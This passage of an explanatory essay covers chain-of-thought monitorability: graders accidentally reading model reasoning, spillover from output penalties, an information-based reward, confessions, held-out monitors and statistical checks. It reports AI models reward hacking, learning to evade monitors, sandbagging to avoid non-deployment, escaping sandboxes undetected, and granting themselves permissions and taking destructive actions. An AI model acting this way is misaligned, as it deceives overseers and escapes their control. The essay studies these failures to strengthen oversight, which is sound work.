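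OpenAI's rerun is valuable because it tests a released model, but it can detect only changes that affect the monitorability score. Its result is compatible with Google's because the reasoning had little or no effect on OpenAI's judge, which scored a small share of the trajectories, whereas Google describes direct pressure.

The error affected only three areas, so a reader of Redwood's post on Anthropic asked whether control over the reasoning is better in software engineering than in those areas. A clear difference would be some evidence that the error mattered. Finding no difference would be less informative, because Anthropic warns that supervising reasoning in training can affect evaluations on quite different tasks.

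Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a given trait more common. Separating the effect of accidentally exposing reasoning to the reward from everything else in the same run requires this kind of measurement, so the paper may lead to a more general method.

### Training on answers also changes the reasoning

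Hiding a model's reasoning from the evaluator doesn't fully protect it, because penalties on the output can also change the reasoning. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note, describes this effect, called spillover, in toy environments. When models were penalised for having some property in their final output, the property also disappeared from their reasoning, even when it was relevant to the task. For example, a model penalised for admitting in its output that it had cheated also stopped mentioning the cheating in its reasoning.

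The mathematics of training shows one way it can happen. Let x be the prompt, c the reasoning and y the final answer. With a reward r(y) that depends only on the answer, training moves the policy in the direction of the average of

r(y) · [∇ log π(c | x) + ∇ log π(y | x, c)].

The first term in the brackets makes the reasoning more or less likely, and the second does the same for the answer that follows it. The reward multiplies both, so reasoning that usually leads to low-scoring answers becomes rarer even though the evaluator never sees it.

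Suppose an answer loses one point if it admits to a shortcut. Suppose also that answers admit to the shortcut 60% of the time when the reasoning discusses it and 5% of the time when it doesn't. Answers then lose an average of 0.6 points when the reasoning discusses the shortcut, compared with 0.05 when it doesn't. Training will make such reasoning less common unless it improves the work enough to make up the difference.

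The other route is that the same network writes both the reasoning and the answer. If training teaches it to avoid a subject in its answers, it may also avoid that subject in its reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood suspects this is a particular problem for Anthropic's models, which he thinks don't distinguish strongly between reasoning and answers and sometimes do their thinking in the answer.

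Developers can also put indirect pressure on an agent's reasoning when they act on what a monitor finds. Suppose training tasks contain 100 loopholes, and the monitor finds the 95 that the agent discusses. If engineers fix those, the agent can still exploit the five it doesn't discuss, and training reinforces that undisclosed cheating. Baker and colleagues raised this concern about their own work but had found no evidence of the effect. Anthropic faces a similar risk because it fixes problems that its monitors reveal. It tries to limit the risk by looking for root causes and by never using its monitors to choose between fixes.

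### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer

A deliberate reward might make reasoning more informative, even if unplanned pressure can have the opposite effect. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tested such a reward in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*. The reward depends only on whether the reasoning helps predict what the model does next, not on whether the reasoning sounds honest.

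They use mutual information, a measure of how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning, O the output, and Y the property a monitor looks for, such as cheating. An ideal monitor that reads the prompt and the reasoning can be more accurate than one that reads only the prompt, but the gain δ has a limit:

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y; Z | X)),

where I(Y; Z | X) is the information that the reasoning adds about Y. If this is 0.02, for example, reading the reasoning can raise accuracy by at most 20 percentage points. If it is zero, even a perfect monitor gains nothing.

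A developer usually doesn't have labels for Y during training. Anwar and colleagues therefore reward the information that the reasoning adds about the whole output. When Y depends only on the prompt and the output, this has two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X).

The first part is the information the monitor needs. The second is everything else the reasoning reveals about the output, such as which variable names a program will use. Raising the total could therefore raise only the second part, which would not help the monitor.

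The method calculates the reward by comparing each output's probability given its own reasoning with its average probability across all the reasoning in the same GRPO group. Suppose a group has 16 responses, and one output has a probability of 0.8 given its own reasoning and 0.05 given each of the other 15 pieces of reasoning. The average is about 0.097, so the estimate is log(0.8/0.097), or about 2.1. If the output were equally likely given any of the reasoning, the estimate would be zero. The method then adjusts for length and caps the reward.

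The experiments used models with 7 billion parameters, trained on three tasks that each had a loophole. In the coding task, a program could pass by handling only the two visible tests. In the mathematics task, the checker accepted any negative number. In the third, models translated theorems into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and a meaningless statement could pass if it compiled. A monitor read the prompt and the reasoning and judged whether the model was exploiting the loophole.

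On the mathematics and Lean tasks, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply even when training rewarded only the task. The models wrote plausible working and then used the loophole anyway. Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward lowered the monitor's accuracy on all three tasks. In the coding task, the model cheated less for about 400 steps, then resumed once it could evade the monitor.

When Anwar and colleagues added their information reward, the monitor stayed accurate even though the reward still included its verdict. The model stopped cheating on the coding task and never started cheating on the mathematics task. It continued to cheat on Lean, though less than before. GPT-5.4-mini also rated, from 0 to 4, how completely the final models' reasoning explained their answers.

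| Training reward | Coding | Mathematics | Lean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task only | 0.8 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Task and monitor | 1.7 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| Task, monitor and information | 2.6 | 3.3 | 2.5 |

Adding the monitor's verdict raised these ratings for coding and mathematics but made the monitor less accurate. Readability ratings stayed above 3.9 throughout. A developer who checked only whether the reasoning looked complete and readable could therefore have concluded that training against the monitor had done no harm.

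The loopholes may explain why the problem appeared even though the reasoning did not affect the reward. A model can write a negative number without planning, and the researchers had put hints about that loophole in the system prompt. By contrast, Baker and colleagues' agent discussed its cheating openly when its reward depended only on the task.

A model could also learn to exploit the information reward itself. Anwar and colleagues trained a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, on science questions and told it in the prompt that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of reasoning texts that repeated the answer at least twice rose from 4% to 55%. A judge found deliberate attempts to exploit the reward in only about 1% of responses, and the researchers conclude that current models don't generally game it. But the training lasted only 500 steps, so it is weak evidence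 about what would happen in a full-scale run.

### Whether small accidents matter

Redwood argues that campaigners and company staff shouldn't focus too much on preventing accidental grading of reasoning, because other causes may do more damage. Spillover can occur throughout training, whereas OpenAI's mistake affected a small share of trajectories. Models can also inherit habits from earlier models. Early in Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic used transcripts from previous models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Some of the first models in that chain had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

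Greenblatt similarly guesses that Anthropic's models reveal less of their thinking than OpenAI's do, largely because of how Anthropic trains them, though he thinks the accidents aren't the main reason. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the OpenAI study that introduced the monitorability score, also found that OpenAI's models tended to be easier to monitor than other companies'. Neither comparison establishes the cause, since the companies' models differ in many other ways.

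This argument seems right about priorities, but the accidents can still do harm. If later models learn from an affected model's transcripts, a small change could outlast the error that caused it. Accidental exposure is also much easier to prevent than spillover, because a developer can remove the reasoning from what the evaluator receives.

A more fundamental objection is that grading a model's reasoning might be worth doing even if it makes the model harder to monitor. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges in an issue brief that future research may favour this approach. Baker and colleagues' results give it some support, since light training against the monitor produced a better agent. But a developer who continues this training too long gets an agent that looks equally good to the monitor.

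### How much visible reasoning still reveals

Readable reasoning is becoming less informative even without accidents. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. According to the accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

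One of these properties is how much a model needs to write down. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without any visible working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The report puts the previous best among the models AISI had tested at about 6 minutes.

Another is how well a model can control what it writes. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found little such control in leading models. By December, AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures on how often models leave content out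 in ordinary use. The increase in control hasn't been steady. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control than any current model, but nobody knew this when it came out because the test didn't exist yet.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) traces the two abilities to different parts of development. Models that predict text better after their initial training can also solve more without visible reasoning, and some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, since a model that could hide its reasoning may not do so. They still expect reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more capable. Jakub Pachocki,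 one of the study's senior authors, had already written that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing", as quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*.

Monitoring only a model's actions isn't an adequate replacement for reading its reasoning. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are environments that restrict what a model can reach, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped undetected in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

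These trends could make exposure more harmful. A monitor can learn about a plan from the reasoning either because the model needs to write the plan down or because it tends to do so anyway. Redwood thinks training against the reasoning mostly weakens the tendency. As models need to write down less, monitors will depend more on that tendency, so the same accident could reduce what a monitor can learn by more in a future model than it did in Mythos Preview or GPT-5.4.

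## Giving different evaluators different information

A developer can withhold a model's reasoning from the grader that sets the reward and still show it to another evaluator. One judge could score the airline agent's work from its reply, the fare conditions and the tool outputs, while a separate monitor reads the chain of thought and reports to the airline's staff. The monitor can use whatever the reasoning reveals, and the agent gains no reward by hiding it. OpenAI and Anthropic have each built versions of this arrangement.

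### A grader that reads the reasoning in only one stage

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company taught its early reasoning models written safety rules. OpenAI starts with a model trained only to be helpful. It puts the relevant rules in the system prompt, has a model reason about them while answering risky requests, and then deletes the rules from the records. A reward model with access to the rules selects the best records. The model in training learns to imitate these, including the reasoning, so it has to recall the rules without seeing them. The same reward model then scores the model's new answers during reinforcement learning.

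According to BlueDot Impact's *Deliberative alignment*, an explainer from an AI safety training organisation, the reward model reads the reasoning when it selects examples, but only the request and the final answer when it sets rewards. Withholding the reasoning when setting rewards is meant to avoid teaching the model being trained to hide its "bad thoughts" and still act on them.

Hiding a model's reasoning from a grader can make the model's answers harder to judge. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks in code for an untraceable way to pay for a website, so that the police can't find him. The model decodes the message in its reasoning, consults the rules and refuses in one sentence. A grader that sees only the coded message and the refusal has to decode the message itself to know that the refusal was right.

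The first stage still puts some pressure on the reasoning. Baker and colleagues warn that this kind of fine-tuning could introduce reasoning that is harder to monitor, which reinforcement learning might then strengthen.

OpenAI seems to have kept the second half of the arrangement for later models, at least as an aim. It still listed deliberative alignment among its safety methods in December 2025. When a scan of past training runs showed that graders had read the reasoning of GPT-5.4 Thinking and other models, OpenAI treated this as a mistake. It is less clear whether a grader still reads the reasoning when selecting examples for fine-tuning. The aim has also not been enough to keep reasoning equally informative. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, reports lower monitorability than in earlier models.

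### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to get information from a model without grading its reasoning. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a report, called a confession. The report lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and mentions any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores the report only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer.

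Suppose a model has cheated on a coding task and earned 1 point. An honest report has an 80% chance of convincing the second grader and earning another point, while a false denial has a 50% chance.

| What the model reports | Total reward if the scores are separate | Total reward if an admission cancels the task reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Admits cheating | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Denies cheating | 1.5 | 1.5 |

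Separate scores favor honest reports here even though the second grader is easy to fool. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that an honest report is usually the easier way to earn the reward. On a hard task, a genuine attempt might pass the tests 10% of the time and a cheat 50% of the time, so cheating earns more reward. But a model that has cheated can easily show how it did so, and a grader can check one admitted fault more easily than it can search an answer for every possible fault.

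OpenAI tested the method on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, using relatively little computation. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the model practised confessing in 25% of its training. OpenAI then gave it unfamiliar tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, it broke its instructions without confessing in 4.4% of cases.

The 4.4% figure seems to be a share of all cases, not just those in which the model misbehaved, so it is hard to interpret without the rate of misbehaviour. If the model misbehaved in 40% of cases, it concealed or missed 11% of its misbehaviour, but if it misbehaved in 10% of cases, it concealed or missed 44%.

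A second experiment tested the claim that honesty is easier than deception. OpenAI used a weak judge to grade both the answers and the confessions. One task was to write a chef's letter with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, so the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. In its confession, it admitted that the first sentence didn't seem to have 12 words. The judge became worse at spotting failures in the answers, but the model's confessions became more accurate. By the end, the model confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it had failed.

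This is good evidence that a weak grader can reward honest reports, but once someone points it out, a sentence's length is easier to check than a motive. On a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly, confessions appeared to get worse with training. The model had read that OpenAI wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures, it admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below 50%.

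OpenAI found that most other missed confessions came from confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model hadn't detected. A confession also covers only what the model is asked to report, whereas a chain of thought can reveal a problem that nobody expected. Barak and colleagues gave a monitor confessions alongside the reasoning or in place of it. Monitors with confessions did worse than monitors with the reasoning in many tests and better in some. However, several tests measured the influence of a hint, which a model would not normally confess.

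Confessions worked even when the model answered without a chain of thought, so they might remain useful if reasoning becomes unreadable. The grader also doesn't need to know in advance whether the model misbehaved, so OpenAI could add confessions to all its ordinary training tasks.

### Monitors kept out of training

Anthropic compares its approach to the way machine-learning researchers divide their data. They train a model on one set of examples, use a second to choose between versions, and save a third for a final test. The third set is informative because nobody has used it to improve the model.

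In Anthropic's version, the test set is its outer layer of oversight, which consists of monitoring during training, safety audits and monitoring of the model in use. When one of these reveals a problem, staff recreate it in a small, fixed evaluation, which they use to compare possible fixes. The training data for the fix comes from a third source that resembles neither the test set nor the evaluation.

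For example, in early internal use, Claude Mythos Preview gave itself extra permissions and took destructive actions to get around obstacles. Anthropic added training tasks that penalised this behaviour, but didn't copy the settings where it had occurred or adjust the tasks to improve evaluation results. The tasks also gave no reward for finishing the work, because such a reward could have taught the model to misbehave more secretly. If a later version behaves better in the original settings, it has learned something more general than how to pass a test.

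Anthropic's tests of its training monitor show what could happen without this separation. The monitor caught about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks often enough to flag a severe problem. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of hacks that the monitor reliably caught. After one rewrite, every hack still crossed the threshold for a severe problem, but about 40% fell below it when Mythos Preview could read the monitor's reasoning and make up to 50 attempts. Training against the monitor would give a policy far more attempts, but not the monitor's explanations.

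Anthropic made one deliberate exception to this separation. Some of the data for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, came from earlier models' transcripts, and Anthropic filtered these with tools that could read the reasoning. It says it filtered fine-tuning data with the same monitoring tools it used for reinforcement learning, so part of the "test set" did influence training.

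A filter is weaker than a reward because it only selects among transcripts that already exist, so a policy can't keep trying new wording until something gets through. But the filter's effect can build up over successive models. Suppose 5% of an old model's transcripts discuss cheating, and a filter removes four fifths of those. About 1% of the remaining transcripts discuss cheating, and a new model that imitates them will discuss it about as often. If the developer filters that model's transcripts the same way and trains another model on them, the share falls to about 0.2%. Transcripts in which a model cheats without mentioning it stay in the data through every round.

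### Training can damage a monitor it never uses

Penalties on a model's answer can change its reasoning even when the grader doesn't see that reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* proposes two remedies. One uses separate models to write the reasoning and the answer. The other applies the penalty only to the words of the answer, so that it doesn't directly make the preceding reasoning less likely. A summary of the work, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, reports that the remedies made reasoning easier to monitor in two of three settings, with no loss of task performance.

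Held-out monitors can also fail together. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, a study from Aether Research, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on coding tasks that it could pass by writing code that handled only the visible test. The model lost reward when one monitor rated its work as suspicious, and the researchers tracked how well other monitors could still tell hacks from honest code. Some monitors were AI judges, and others were probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. The probes read the activity of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text, so only a change in the text could mislead them.

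Training against a probe made the AI judges worse at detecting hacks, and training against a weak judge made the probes worse. Training against a strong judge made most of the other monitors better, and the model rarely learned to fool the strong judge itself.

In one run, the model learned to fool a weak judge partly by declaring hundreds of times that its code was perfect. It did this with honest code too, so a strong judge that played no part in the training gave high suspicion scores to both hacks and honest solutions. Before training, the strong judge scored a randomly chosen hack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest solution 99.6% of the time, compared with 81% afterwards. The weak judges and the probes could no longer distinguish the two at all.

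The study used one small model and one kind of task, and many of its estimates have wide margins of error, so it doesn't show how often this would happen at a large company. But it does show that a developer can't assume a monitor still works just because it wasn't used to provide reward. The researchers suggest consulting held-out monitors several times during training, since the damage was usually gradual. However, they note that a team that changes its training whenever those monitors report a problem has begun to optimise against them.

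### Choosing models with a held-out test

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that using a test to reject models differs from training on that test in more than speed. Some people object that the two are otherwise alike, because rejecting models that fail also favours models that pass. In the paper's example, 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, meaning one with the intended goals. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones.

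If the developer trains against the test, misaligned models can learn to pass it, and the chance that a passing model is aligned may stay near 10%. If the developer instead discards each model that fails and tries another idea at random, the chance is 50%, because 9 of every 100 ideas give an aligned model that passes and another 9 give a misaligned model that passes.

The calculation is right, but it assumes that each idea succeeds or fails independently. A commenter on the post objects that alignment may be easy, in which case many ideas work, or hard, in which case almost none do. Suppose there is a 20% chance that half the ideas work and an 80% chance that none do. The average is still 10%, and a model that passes on the first attempt is still 50% likely to be aligned. But a developer who keeps trying will eventually get a pass even if no idea works. The chance that the passing model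 is aligned is then 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%. If the first five models failed and the sixth passed, the chance that the sixth is aligned is about 6%.

A held-out test is therefore more useful if the developer records how many models failed it and treats repeated failure as a reason to stop. Real developers also use earlier results, rather than chance, to decide what to try next, which brings selection closer to training. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* replies to the post that training objectives already contain many signals correlated with alignment, so the choice is which ones to hold in reserve.

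I would still expect selection among a handful of models to do much less damage than thousands of training updates.

### Changing one part of a trajectory

All these arrangements depend on each evaluator seeing only what its developer intended. One check Redwood Research suggests is to read a random sample of exactly what the reward code received. If 8% of episodes exposed the reasoning, as in Anthropic's largest error, a sample of 100 would have a 99.98% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰) of including at least one such episode. If only 0.01% did, the chance would be about 1%.

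The other check is to change only the reasoning in a trajectory and see whether the score changes. Researchers use the same method to test the effect of labels and filenames. The check can run automatically on many trajectories, and it tests both whether the grader receives the reasoning and whether the reasoning affects the score.

An AI judge may score the same text differently each time, so the developer first has to measure this noise by scoring unchanged trajectories twice. Suppose a judge's repeated scores for the same trajectory, on a scale from 0 to 10, have a standard deviation of 1. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The average difference over n trajectories has a standard error of 1.41/√n, which is about 0.07 for 400 trajectories, so chance alone will usually give an average between −0.14 and 0.14.

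| True effect of the reasoning on the score | Size relative to the standard error, 400 trajectories | Trajectories needed for an 80% chance of detecting it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 points | 7.1 | 63 |
| 0.05 points | 0.7 | about 6,300 |
| 0.005 points | 0.07 | about 630,000 |

With 400 trajectories, the test would easily detect an effect of half a point but would probably miss one of 0.05 points. Training can still respond to the smaller effect because it uses many more scores. Over N scores, a consistent penalty of 0.05 adds up to 0.05N points, while random noise adds up to about √N. Both are 20 after 400 scores, but after a million the penalty totals 50,000 points and the noise about 1,000. Whether this would noticeably change the reasoning also depends on what else the reward favours.

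GRPO can make a small difference in scores much larger. Suppose eight responses all solve a problem. A judge with no random noise gives 9.00 to the four whose reasoning sounds confident and 8.95 to the four whose reasoning expresses doubt. Because GRPO rescales each group's scores, the confident responses get +1 and the doubtful ones get −1, just as they would if the gap had been five points.

An average can also hide a large but rare effect. Suppose the judge deducts 5 points when the reasoning mentions a shortcut, which happens once in 1,000 trajectories, and otherwise ignores the reasoning. The average effect is 0.005 points, and a random sample of 400 trajectories has a 67% chance of containing no such case. Redwood Research had this kind of possibility in mind when it warned that OpenAI's comparison of graders could miss a harmful effect.

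The developer can do better by choosing what to change. If someone adds an admission of a shortcut to the reasoning in just 20 trajectories, the standard error is 0.32, so a drop of 5 points would be obvious. This method finds only the effects that someone thought to look for, and the added sentence has to fit the rest of the trajectory, because a judge might otherwise react to the mismatch. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a filtering method for a related problem, in which noise swamps the effect of a change on some test items.

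### What separate evaluators cost

A second evaluator needs its own computation. Confessions require the model to write another text and a grader to read it. A held-out monitor can use less computation than a grader because it doesn't have to read every trajectory, but a small sample can miss rare behaviour. If a model does something alarming once in 10,000 trajectories, a million trajectories contain about 100 cases. A monitor that reads 1% of the trajectories has only a 63% chance of seeing at least one.

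Keeping the evaluators separate also takes work. Redwood guesses that Anthropic's errors arose because many teams were building training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking that all of them hid the reasoning. It estimates that someone could have noticed the problem in Claude Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 within a few hours, and that setting up a fairly reliable process to catch tasks that exposed the reasoning before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks.
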